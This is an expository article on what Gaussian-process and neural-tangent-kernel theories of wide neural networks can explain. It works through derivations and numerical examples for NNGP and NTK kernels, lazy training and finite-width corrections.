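# What near-Gaussian theories of wide neural networks can and cannot explain about learned structure in data

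## Networks, Gaussian processes and the claim to be tested

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. For most networks, nobody can say in detail what the tuned parameters represent. Mathematics gives an unusually complete answer for very wide networks. As a network's layers grow wider, its behaviour approaches that of a Gaussian process, an older and much simpler statistical model whose predictions can be computed with one line of linear algebra. A large body of theory builds on this fact. How much of what real networks learn from data the theory can explain is disputed, partly because the two words central to the dispute, "Gaussian" and "correlational", each have several meanings.

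### Layers, weights and training

The simplest useful network has one hidden layer. Its input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$; for a photograph these could be the brightness values of the pixels. The hidden layer has $N$ neurons. Neuron $i$ multiplies each input coordinate by a weight $W_{ij}$, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. One common choice of $\sigma$, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation, $\varphi_i(x)$, and the network's output is a weighted sum of all the activations:

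$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i\,\varphi_i(x),\qquad \varphi_i(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}W_{ij}\,x_j+b_i\Big).$$

A deep network feeds the activations of one layer into the next. The relevant sizes are the width $N$ (neurons per hidden layer), the depth $L$ (number of layers), the input dimension $d$, and the sample count $P$ (number of training examples).

Before training, the weights are set at random, usually by drawing each one independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance is smaller in wider networks so that the output keeps a moderate size. Randomness matters because neurons that started with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and stay identical.

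Training then needs examples with known answers, inputs $x_1,\dots,x_P$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_P$. A loss function adds up the errors, for instance $\tfrac12\sum_\mu (f(x_\mu)-y_\mu)^2$, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the output weights, with step size $\eta$, one step is

$$\theta_i \;\to\; \theta_i-\eta\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)\,\varphi_i(x_\mu).$$

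Gradient descent updates the inner weights $W_{ij}$ and biases $b_i$ in a similar way. The slides *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, which set out the network in this form, contrast two procedures. The first leaves the inner weights at their random starting values and fits only the $\theta_i$. The functions $\varphi_i$ are then "random features", chosen without regard to the labels, and the fit is ordinary linear regression on them. The second, which is the usual practice, trains all the parameters, so the $\varphi_i$ can change to suit the task. Feature learning means that training on the labels changes the hidden layers' representation of the data by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. According to the same slides, the inner weights of a sufficiently wide network barely change even when gradient descent can adjust every parameter, so the network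 behaves as it would under the first procedure.

The MNIST dataset, for example, contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so $d = 784$. For these images, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and a single output has 784,000 inner weights, 1,000 biases and 1,000 output weights.

### Covariance, and what it misses

The mean of a random variable $X$ is its average value, $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The covariance of two variables measures whether they tend to lie above or below their means together:

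$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The second-order statistics of a set of variables are their means and pairwise covariances.

Zero covariance does not imply independence. Let $X$ take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with equal probability, and let $Y = X^2$. Then $X$ determines $Y$, but $\mathbb{E}[X]=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X^3]=0$, so their covariance is zero. When $Y=1$, $X$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, and the two contributions to the covariance cancel.

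Cumulants pick up what covariance misses. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For three variables, the joint cumulant is the average product of their deviations from their means. From the fourth order on there is something to subtract. For four variables with mean zero,

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z,W)=\mathbb{E}[XYZW]-\mathbb{E}[XY]\mathbb{E}[ZW]-\mathbb{E}[XZ]\mathbb{E}[YW]-\mathbb{E}[XW]\mathbb{E}[YZ],$$

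which is the part of the four-way average that the pairwise covariances do not already account for. In the example above, the third cumulant that counts $X$ twice and $Y$ once is $\mathbb{E}[X^2(Y-\tfrac23)]=\tfrac23-\tfrac49=\tfrac29$. It is not zero, and so it registers the dependence. Higher-order statistics are whatever the cumulants of order three and above measure.

If a set of variables is jointly Gaussian, every cumulant beyond second order vanishes, and the means and covariances fix the entire distribution. Two jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are therefore independent. The cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants. The notes *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024) list an argument from this additivity among the standard reasons why averages of many independent quantities come out Gaussian.

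### Kernels and the regression formula

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that assigns any two inputs a number representing their similarity. For any finite set of inputs, the matrix of pairwise similarities must be a possible covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the corresponding random variables would have negative variance.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean (zero from here on) and its covariance $k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]$, which is a kernel, therefore determine it completely. If we fix two inputs, draw a wide network's weights at random a thousand times, and plot the pair of outputs each time, the points form a Gaussian cloud, as they would for a Gaussian process. This happens because each output is a sum of many independent random contributions. The post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning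 theory (three days ago)* traces this line of work to a 1994 paper by Radford Neal on networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer.

Suppose now that an unknown function comes from a Gaussian process and that its values at $P$ inputs are known. What is the best guess at a new input $x_*$? Try a weighted sum of the known values, $\sum_\mu a_\mu y_\mu$, and choose the weights so that the remaining error has zero covariance with every known value. This requires $K a = k_*$, where $K$ is the $P\times P$ table of similarities among the training inputs and $k_*$ lists the similarities between the new input and each of them. For Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence, so the known values hold no further information about the error, and no cleverer, nonlinear use of them could improve the guess. Solving for the weights gives

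$$\hat f(x_*)=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y .$$

In words, the prediction is the row of similarities between the new input and the training examples, times the inverse of the matrix $K$ of similarities among the training examples, times the labels. If the labels are noisy or $K$ has no inverse, we add a small constant to the diagonal of $K$ before inverting it.

A case with two training examples shows what the inverse does. Each example has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and their labels are $+1$ and $-1$. A new input has similarity 0.8 to the positive example and 0.4 to the negative one. Adding up the labels weighted by similarity would give $0.8-0.4=0.4$. The formula instead gives 0.8, with a weight of 0.8 on the positive example and exactly zero on the negative one. The inverse gives the negative example no weight because the new input is only as similar to it as expected from the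 new input's similarity to the positive example ($0.8\times0.5=0.4$).

The weights 0.8 and 0 came from the similarities alone, so different labels would have changed the prediction but not the weights. The same is true of any fixed-kernel model, meaning any learner whose kernel is set before the labels are used. In such a model, the labels have no influence on which inputs count as similar.

Wide networks fit this description in the Gaussian limit, where the width goes to infinity with a standard choice of how the output scales with width. In this limit, the network becomes a Gaussian process and its kernel does not change during training. Real networks have finite width, and the fullest textbook treatment of that case is *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021). A main result of the book is that a finite network's predictions follow nearly Gaussian distributions,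 and that the ratio of depth to width, $L/N$, controls how far they deviate. Roberts and colleagues also use these deviations to explain how networks learn nontrivial representations. In the near-Gaussian regime, the width is large compared with both the depth and the sample count, and departures from the limit are small enough to compute as a series.

### Vaintrob's claim

In January 2025 Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob, who were reviewing basic research on AI alignment and interpretability at the organisation PIBBSS, began a series of posts on what physics might offer the study of neural networks. Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Greenspan (2025) introduced the theme in *Is AI Physical?* on 14 January. Later that month, in *Renormalization Redux*, Greenspan and Vaintrob (2025) proposed borrowing the statistical methods of quantum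 field theory, without anything specifically quantum. In the language of field theory, the Gaussian limit describes particles that do not interact, and finite width introduces weak interactions. The physics vocabulary is optional. In *The Laws of Large Numbers*, Vaintrob promises to explain the main points in terms of statistics, with cumulants as the central quantity.

A reader asked whether the approach had to assume that trained networks stay fairly homogeneous, with little specialisation among their parts. Vaintrob replied that neither he nor Greenspan thinks AI is in the near-Gaussian regime. A key reason, he wrote, is that "Gaussian models can not model any regularities of the data beyond correlational ones". He added that it is "a big accident" that Gaussian methods can learn MNIST.

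The reply contains three assertions that need different kinds of evidence. The claim that Gaussian models capture only correlational regularities is about a class of mathematical objects, so proofs and counterexamples can settle it once its terms are clear. Testing whether present AI systems lie outside the regime requires measurements on trained networks. The remark about MNIST concerns one dataset, but calling success there an "accident" also implies that it should not carry over to harder data. Berman and colleagues had obtained promising results on MNIST with a related method, but in a footnote in *Renormalization Redux*, Greenspan and Vaintrob doubt that these will scale to models that require what they call rich learning, since MNIST and similar simple image tasks happen to suit Gaussian learning.

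The post is less one-sided than the reply. In its main text, Greenspan and Vaintrob report that some simple experiments suggest the infinite-width approximation is good even at small, realistic widths, and they wonder, half joking, whether everything might be Gaussian after all. Vaintrob also expects near-Gaussian theory to be useful for describing what other interpretations of a network leave unexplained, so he did not mean his claim as a dismissal. Both have continued to work on the broader subject, and they are among the twelve people who wrote *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a research programme.

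### What is supposed to be Gaussian

To call something Gaussian is to say how it varies, so it helps to ask what varies and what stays put.

| Candidate | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The input data | The example, drawn from the dataset | No network is involved |
| The outputs of a random network | The weights, drawn afresh each time | The inputs |
| The activations of one trained network | The example | The weights |

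The theory of wide networks needs only the outputs to be Gaussian over random weights, and it derives this from the width rather than assuming it. Vaintrob likewise replied that researchers in this line of work usually assume a width that is large compared with the depth and the number of datapoints, not Gaussian inputs or outputs.

The Gaussian limit for wide networks does not require Gaussian data. MNIST images are not Gaussian, since the corner pixels are black in nearly all of them, but the limit still applies because the kernel treats each image as a fixed input. Confusion is easy because statistical physicists often study networks on Gaussian data with labels from a simple known rule, and those results may depend on the inputs being Gaussian.

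In a single trained network, a histogram of one neuron's total input, before the activation function, across a dataset of images is weak evidence of whether the network is near its Gaussian limit. The total is a sum over $d$ pixels, and sums over many pixels often look bell-shaped whatever the width of the network. A lopsided histogram is equally weak evidence against the limit, because a neuron with fixed weights is a fixed function of the data and can inherit any irregularity the data has.

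### What "correlational" could mean

Vaintrob did not define "correlational", and the word can be read in at least three ways. A dataset is a table with $P$ rows, one per example, and $d$ columns, one per input coordinate. Correlations can be between rows or between columns.

On the pairwise-similarity reading, the learner uses the training inputs only through a similarity score for each pair of examples. These scores form the $P\times P$ matrix $K$. The learner never computes a quantity from three examples that cannot be reduced to pairwise scores.

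The input-covariance reading concerns the columns. It says that the learner depends on the inputs only through their means and their $d\times d$ covariance matrix, which for images measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If this reading were right, the learner would learn the same thing from any two datasets with the same means and covariances, even if their higher-order statistics differed and the images looked completely different to a person.

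The third possibility is that the learner picks up only linear relations, so its prediction is always a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. Such a learner would find no relation in the example of $X$ and $X^2$. A function can be linear in its parameters without being linear in its inputs, but readers may confuse the two because discussions of wide networks often describe the limit as linear, as Greenspan and Vaintrob do.

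All three readings are true for the plain dot-product kernel, $k(x,x')=\sum_j x_jx'_j$, on data with mean zero. The regression formula, with its small constant on the diagonal, reduces to ordinary regularised linear regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, and the weights depend only on the covariances among the coordinates and between each coordinate and the label. Someone thinking of this case can use "correlational" in all three senses without noticing. The kernels of wide networks contain the nonlinear function $\sigma$, and for them, whether the claim is true depends on which reading is meant.

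## Deriving the Gaussian limit of a network

We can calculate two kernels for a very wide network from its activation function, its depth and the variance of its random weights. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel is the covariance of a random network's outputs at two inputs before training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) governs how the outputs change when gradient descent trains every layer. Both derivations use the fact that an average over many independent neurons barely varies from one random network to the next.

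### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer and, for simplicity, no biases. The first-layer weights $W_{ij}$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The output weights $\theta_i$ are independent Gaussians with variance $c/N$, where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. Write $h_i(x)=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ for the total input to neuron $i$, its preactivation. The output is then

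$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i\,\sigma\big(h_i(x)\big),$$

a sum of $N$ independent terms, each with a variance proportional to $1/N$. By the central limit theorem this sum tends to a Gaussian as $N$ grows, provided the activations have finite variance. The theorem also has a version for lists of numbers, which covers the outputs at any finite set of inputs together, as the definition of a Gaussian process requires. Neal made this argument in his 1994 paper, and it is the starting point for Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*.

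The mean of the limiting process is zero. In the covariance, the cross terms between different neurons vanish because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The $N$ remaining terms are equal on average, so

$$K^{1}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]=c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the preactivations of a single neuron at $x$ and $x'$. They are weighted sums of Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian at any width, with covariance $x\cdot x'=\sum_j x_jx'_j$.

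A second derivation of the same result shows what finite width changes. If we draw the hidden layer first and hold it fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the Gaussian $\theta_i$, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance $\frac{c}{N}\sum_i\sigma(h_i(x))\sigma(h_i(x'))$. This covariance varies slightly from one hidden layer to another, so over all draws the output follows a mixture of Gaussians. As $N$ grows, the average over neurons converges by the law of large numbers, and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian. For ReLU units with $c=2$ and an input of length 1, the output variance for a fixed hidden layer has mean 1 and standard deviation about $2.24/\sqrt N$ across draws, which is 7% at width 1,000.

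### Deeper networks

Suppose that the preactivations in some layer are already independent draws from a Gaussian process with kernel $K^{\ell}$. Each neuron in the next layer adds up $N$ independent terms, and the calculation above applies again:

$$K^{\ell+1}(x,x')=c\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim K^{\ell}}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big],\qquad K^{0}(x,x')=x\cdot x'.$$

If the network has biases, we add their variance at every layer. The expectation involves only two jointly Gaussian variables, so we can compute the next layer's kernel at $(x,x')$ from $K^\ell(x,x)$, $K^\ell(x',x')$ and $K^\ell(x,x')$. Applying this step $L$ times gives the NNGP kernel of a network with $L$ hidden layers.

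The assumption at the start of this argument holds exactly only if the layer below is already infinitely wide. Lee and colleagues satisfy it by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time. In a real network every layer is finite, and neurons in the same layer are slightly dependent because they share the random fluctuations of the layer below. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could in principle affect the distribution in the next. They prove that the Gaussian limit still holds for any fixed number of hidden layers whose widths all grow together, possibly at different rates. They assume that the activation function grows at most linearly, $|\sigma(u)|\le a+m|u|$ for some constants $a$ and $m$, which is true of all the common choices but not of an exponential.

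The result extends beyond fully connected networks. In *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) derive the corresponding recursion for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. In this limit, the number of filters in each layer (the channels) goes to infinity while the image and filter sizes stay fixed. Networks with attention layers, the main component of language models, also have a Gaussian limit, again with independent random weights of suitably small variance.

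In all of these results, only the width grows. The depth, the input dimension, the inputs and the number of examples $P$ stay fixed.

### The training equation

So far the network is random and has learned nothing. To follow it through training, collect all its parameters, from every layer, in one list $w_1,w_2,\dots$ and let gradient descent take very small steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, which goes by the name of gradient flow, each parameter moves continuously downhill on the squared loss:

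$$\frac{dw_p}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)\frac{\partial f(x_\mu)}{\partial w_p}.$$

The output at any input $x$ changes because the parameters change. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_p}\frac{dw_p}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_p}.$$

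$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much a small correction at one input changes the output at another. If $\Theta(x,x_\mu)$ is large, reducing the error on example $\mu$ also changes the output at $x$ a lot.

The equation is exact for a network of any width, but we cannot solve it on its own because $\Theta$ depends on the parameters, which change during training. We would also need an equation for $\Theta$, and then one for each new quantity in that equation. Bahri and colleagues write out this sequence of equations, which in general does not end. In the Gaussian limit, $\Theta$ stays constant during training, so the first equation is enough.

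### Why the kernel stays constant

For the derivatives it helps to write the output weights as $\theta_i=\sqrt{c/N}\,a_i$, where each $a_i$ has variance 1, and to treat the $a_i$ as the trainable parameters. For one hidden layer,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_i}=\sqrt{\frac cN}\,\sigma(h_i(x)),\qquad \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}=\sqrt{\frac cN}\,a_i\,\sigma'(h_i(x))\,x_j ,$$

and multiplying and summing gives

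$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac cN\sum_i\sigma(h_i(x))\sigma(h_i(x'))+\Big(\frac cN\sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma'(h_i(x))\sigma'(h_i(x'))\Big)\,x\cdot x'.$$

Both sums are averages over neurons. At the start of training they are close to their expected values, so nearly every wide random network has approximately the same $\Theta$.

Every derivative above contains the factor $1/\sqrt N$, so each weight moves at a speed proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The kernel does not shrink with width, so the time needed to fit the data does not grow with width. By the end of training, a typical weight has therefore moved a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$, although its initial size was of order 1. The network still fits its labels because gradient descent moves the weights in a coordinated way. Each weight changes the output by order $1/\sqrt N\times1/\sqrt N=1/N$, and the $N$ changes add up to order 1.

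The kernel is an average over neurons, so this addition does not amplify its change. If each term changes by at most order $1/\sqrt N$, so does the average. In the limit, the kernel therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

Jacot and colleagues prove this for networks of any fixed depth, on a finite dataset and over a fixed training time, with the widths going to infinity one after another. The limiting kernel has a recursion of its own:

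$$\Theta^{\ell+1}(x,x')=K^{\ell+1}(x,x')+c\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim K^{\ell}}\big[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)\big]\;\Theta^{\ell}(x,x'),\qquad \Theta^0=K^0.$$

Their proof that the kernel stays constant assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but they doubt that the smoothness is necessary, and their own 2018 experiments used ReLU networks. In one of these, 200 steps of gradient descent visibly enlarged the kernel at width 500 and left it almost unchanged at width 10,000.

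With $\Theta$ constant, the training equation is linear and has an explicit solution. The errors on the training set shrink exponentially, fastest along the directions in which the $P\times P$ matrix $\Theta$ has its largest eigenvalues. If the matrix has an inverse, the network ends at

$$f_\infty(x_*)=\Theta_*^{\top}\Theta^{-1}y+\Big(f_0(x_*)-\Theta_*^{\top}\Theta^{-1}f_0\Big),$$

where $\Theta_*$ lists the kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, $f_0(x_*)$ is the output at the new input before training, and $f_0$ without an argument lists the initial outputs on the training set. The first term is the regression formula with the NTK as its kernel. The bracket is left over from the random starting function and averages to zero over many starts.

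### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Since the weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values $w_p^{(0)}$ describes the network well throughout training:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_p\big(w_p-w_p^{(0)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial w_p}.$$

Training the linearized network is linear regression with the network's initial derivatives as features. The model is linear in the parameters but not in $x$. Researchers call this kind of training lazy. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach found that nonlinear models other than neural networks also become lazy under a suitable scaling.

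We can see this in a model with one parameter. Let the output be $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, start at $w=1$, where the output is 0, and train towards a target of 1. Training stops when $w^2=1+1/\alpha$. The tangent kernel is $(df/dw)^2=4\alpha^2w^2$, so it grows by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$ during training. With $\alpha=1$, $w$ moves from 1 to 1.41 and the kernel doubles. With $\alpha=100$, $w$ moves only to 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1%. When the output scale $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in $w$ is enough to reach the target, and $w^2$ is nearly linear over so short a distance.

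Widening a network under the standard scaling has the same effect. The output above equals $\sqrt N$ times an average over neurons, so $\alpha$ increases with width. The Gaussian limit therefore depends on how the output scales with width, not on width alone. Mean-field scaling, which drops the $\sqrt N$, has an infinite-width limit in which the kernel can change.

### What each kernel describes

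The NNGP kernel is used in Bayesian learning, which treats the distribution of random weights as a prior belief and reweights it by how well each setting of the weights fits the data. Lee and colleagues show that, for a network in the Gaussian limit, the resulting prediction is the regression formula with the NNGP kernel. If the labels are noisy, a constant is added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

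The same kernel also describes gradient descent on the output weights alone. The only trainable parameters are then the $a_i$, so the sum that defines $\Theta$ reduces to its first part, which is $K^1$ in the limit. With $K^1$ in place of $\Theta$ in the formula for $f_\infty$, both the mean and the spread over random starts agree with the Bayesian answer for noiseless labels.

Training every layer adds the second part of $\Theta$, which comes from the lower weights. These weights contribute to the fit even though the change in each hidden activation vanishes as width grows, because the combined effect of those changes on the output does not vanish. Jacot and colleagues call this "somewhat counterintuitive", since people usually suppose that hidden layers learn good representations. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) classes both kernels as theories of lazy learning, because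 the internal representations in the NNGP do not depend on the labels and the NTK captures only small changes of the weights from their starting values.

Of the three readings of "correlational", pairwise similarity is exactly right for either kernel. Such a learner can also find nonlinear relations, because $K^1$ is a nonlinear function of $x\cdot x'$. Jacot and colleagues prove that when a network has biases, at least one hidden layer and an activation function that is not a polynomial, the limiting NTK matrix is invertible for any set of distinct inputs of length 1. A network in the limit can therefore fit any labels on such inputs. This result does not determine how many examples the network needs to predict well on new ones.

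### An example with ReLU units

We can compute the averages for the ReLU with plane geometry. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\psi$ to each other lie in a plane, and only the part of a neuron's weight vector in that plane affects its preactivations. The direction of that part is uniformly random. The neuron is active on both inputs when this direction makes less than a right angle with each, which happens for a fraction $(\pi-\psi)/2\pi$ of directions. Since the ReLU has slope 1 when active and 0 otherwise, this fraction is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]$. Averaging the product of the two activations over the same directions gives $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]=\frac{1}{2\pi}[\sin\psi+(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi]$.

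Now set $c=2$, so that the weights above the first layer have variance 2 divided by the fan-in, the number of inputs a neuron receives. The ReLU discards half of the mean square of its input and the factor 2 restores it, so $K^\ell(x,x)=1$ in every layer and the off-diagonal values are cosines. For one hidden layer,

$$K^1=\frac{\sin\psi+(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi}{\pi},\qquad \Theta^1=K^1+\frac{\pi-\psi}{\pi}\cos\psi .$$

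(Here the first-layer weights have variance 1. If they had variance $2/d$ as well, every entry of both kernels would be smaller or larger by the factor $2/d$. The cosines and the noiseless predictions would not change.)

Two inputs at 60 degrees to each other have a cosine of 0.5. After one hidden layer it becomes $(0.866+1.047)/3.142=0.609$. Repeating the calculation with the new angle gives 0.684 after two hidden layers and 0.738 after three. The NTK for one hidden layer is $0.609+\tfrac23\times0.5=0.942$ between the two inputs and $1+1=2$ on the diagonal, where the output weights and the first layer each contribute 1.

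Let these two inputs be the training set, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The test input, also of length 1, lies 30 degrees from the positive example and 60 degrees from the negative one. The formulas then give:

| One hidden layer, ReLU, $c=2$ | NNGP kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1 | 2 |
| Inputs 60° apart | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| Inputs 30° apart | 0.881 | 1.603 |
| Weight on the positive example | 0.811 | 0.745 |
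| Weight on the negative example | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| Mean prediction | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation over random starts | 0.46 | 0.47 |

With labels $+1$ and $-1$, the regression formula behind the NTK column simplifies to a ratio of differences, $(1.603-0.942)/(2-0.942)=0.62$. The plain dot-product kernel, which amounts to linear regression, would predict 0.73. The spread is large because two examples only weakly constrain the output in a third direction. A single wide network that starts from random weights and fits both labels perfectly could easily output 0.2 or 1.0 at the test input.

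The eigenvalues of the NTK matrix are $2+0.942$ and $2-0.942$. The larger corresponds to changes that raise or lower both outputs together, and the smaller to changes that move them in opposite directions. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common 2.8 times as fast as it learns their difference. Gradient descent takes finite steps in practice, but according to Bahri and colleagues the limit still holds if the step size stays below 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues, a bound of 0.5 here.

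Jacot and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2018 with deeper networks, four training points on a circle, and ten random starts at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000. At both widths, the fitted functions had roughly the mean and spread of the limit, although 50 neurons per layer is already a lot for four data points.

### Common mistakes

**Mixing parameterisations.** We can draw an output weight $\theta_i$ from a distribution with variance $c/N$ and train it directly, or draw $a_i$ with variance 1, multiply it by $\sqrt{c/N}$ in the formula and train $a_i$. Bahri and colleagues call the first standard parameterisation and the second NTK parameterisation. Both, not only the first, have the standard scaling of the output with width. They define the same random functions and the same NNGP kernel, but their gradients differ. In the example, training $\theta_i$ instead of $a_i$ multiplies the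 output layer's part of the NTK by $N/2$ and leaves the first layer's part unchanged. At width 1,000, the output layer then contributes 500 to the diagonal and the first layer contributes 1.

To keep training stable, the step size must now shrink in proportion to $1/N$. If all the weights share that step size, the first layer's contribution disappears as the network widens, and the mean prediction tends to 0.70 instead of 0.62. Computing the NTK in one parameterisation and training the network in the other produces a discrepancy unrelated to finite width. The meaning of a step size also depends on the parameterisation. Jacot and colleagues, for example, compare training with a step size of 1.0 in their parameterisation to training a conventional network of width 100 with a step size of 0.01.

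Every expectation in the derivation is over the weights, so "Gaussian outputs" does not mean that the data are Gaussian. In the example, the inputs are three particular vectors with no distribution, and 0.47 is the standard deviation of the output at one input across many networks.

If the width is infinite and we keep adding ReLU layers, the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.609, 0.684, 0.738 and on towards 1. Lee and colleagues report that this happens for ReLU networks whatever the variances of the weights and biases. Eventually the kernel barely distinguishes any two inputs. The paper's Gaussian process models fell to chance accuracy once the remaining differences were too small for the computer's numerical precision. If the depth instead grows along with the width, the network need not approach the Gaussian limit, because the corrections depend on the ratio of depth to width, $L/N$.

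The argument for constancy assumed a fixed number of examples. In the straight-line approximation, the parameter vector travels a squared distance of $(y-f_0)^{\top}\Theta^{-1}(y-f_0)$. For a fixed dataset, this approaches a finite value as the network widens, so the share of each of the $N$ neurons vanishes. But the distance grows with more examples. If the labels contain independent noise of variance $s^2$, the squared distance for the one-layer network above is on average at least $s^2P/2$, or $s^2P/(2N)$ per neuron. The per-neuron bound goes to zero only if the width grows faster than the number of examples. With ten times as many noisy examples as neurons, the approximation would require each neuron to move substantially, which contradicts the small movement that justified using it. Helias and colleagues therefore separately treat the case in which $P$ and $N$ grow in proportion, using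 methods that let the kernel adapt to the labels.

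## Correcting for finite width, and checking that the correction is small

Real networks have finite width, so the distribution of their outputs over random weights is only approximately Gaussian. Perturbation theory starts from the Gaussian answer and adds corrections in powers of a small number. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019) calculates the first correction, of order $1/N$ for width $N$, for deep fully connected networks with any activation function. Roberts and colleagues extend the same approach to trained networks.

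Whether the correction is small depends on two ratios. The ratio of depth to width, $L/N$, controls how far a random network is from Gaussian before training. The ratio of examples to width, $P/N$, matters once the network has to fit data, and in practice it is usually much larger than $L/N$.

### Why finite networks are not Gaussian

Like the output of a network with one hidden layer, a preactivation $h$ in a deeper layer is exactly Gaussian once we hold the layers below it fixed. At a single input $x$, its variance is

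$$G=\frac cN\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(h_j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the neurons below. Over all random networks $G$ itself varies, with mean $K$ (the kernel at $x$, up to small corrections) and some variance $V$. Since $\mathbb{E}[h^4]=3\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$, the fourth cumulant of $h$ is $3V$. It would be zero for a Gaussian.

Different neurons $i$ and $k$ in the same layer have zero covariance but share the same $G$. If $G$ is large, both tend to take large values, positive or negative, so their squares have covariance $V$. So the neurons are uncorrelated but dependent, like $X$ and $X^2$ in the earlier example. In the Gaussian limit, $V$ vanishes and they become independent.

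In the first hidden layer $V=0$, because the preactivations there are exactly Gaussian at any width.

### How the fourth cumulant grows with depth

The simplest case is a deep linear network, with $\sigma(u)=u$ and $c=1$. It can only compute linear functions of $x$, yet its outputs over random weights are not Gaussian. If a layer's preactivations have variance $G$, we can write them as $h_j=\sqrt G\,z_j$ with independent standard Gaussians $z_j$. The variance in the next layer is then

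$$G'=G\times\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N z_j^2 .$$

The average on the right has mean 1 and variance $2/N$. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies $G$ by an independent random factor close to 1. The mean of $G$ stays the same, and its mean square follows the recursion

$$\mathbb{E}[G'^2]=\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

After $L$ hidden layers this gives

$$V=\Big[\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^{L}-1\Big]K^2\approx\frac{2L}{N}K^2 .$$

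Roberts and colleagues obtain the same recursion by averaging products of four weights. Each layer contributes an error of order $1/N$, and these errors add up over $L$ layers, so the expansion parameter is $L/N$ rather than $1/N$.

The same argument applies to the ReLU with $c=2$, because $\sigma(\sqrt G z)=\sqrt G\,\sigma(z)$. Only the variance of the random factor changes, from $2/N$ to $5/N$. At width 1,000, this gives the 7% variation calculated earlier for one hidden layer. The standard deviation of $G$ grows to 23% of its mean with 10 hidden layers of that width, and to 80% with 100.

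The expansion is useful because cumulants beyond the fourth are even smaller. For the linear network with $r=L/N$, the quantity that determines the fourth cumulant is about $2r$ and the one that determines the sixth is about $12r^2$, both in units of the kernel. At $r=0.01$ these are 0.02 and 0.0012, so we lose little accuracy by stopping at the fourth.

At $r=1$ the expansion is useless. The logarithm of $G$ is a sum of many independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, with mean $-1$ and variance 2 if we start from $K=1$. The average of $G$ over networks is still 1, but its median is 0.37. About one network in twenty has $G$ below 0.04, and about one in twenty has $G$ above 3.7. Roberts and colleagues describe networks with $r\gg1$ as chaotic, since the signal explodes in some random draws and dies out in others. They also find that taking the width to infinity first gives a Gaussian process,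 whereas taking the depth to infinity first makes the higher cumulants diverge.

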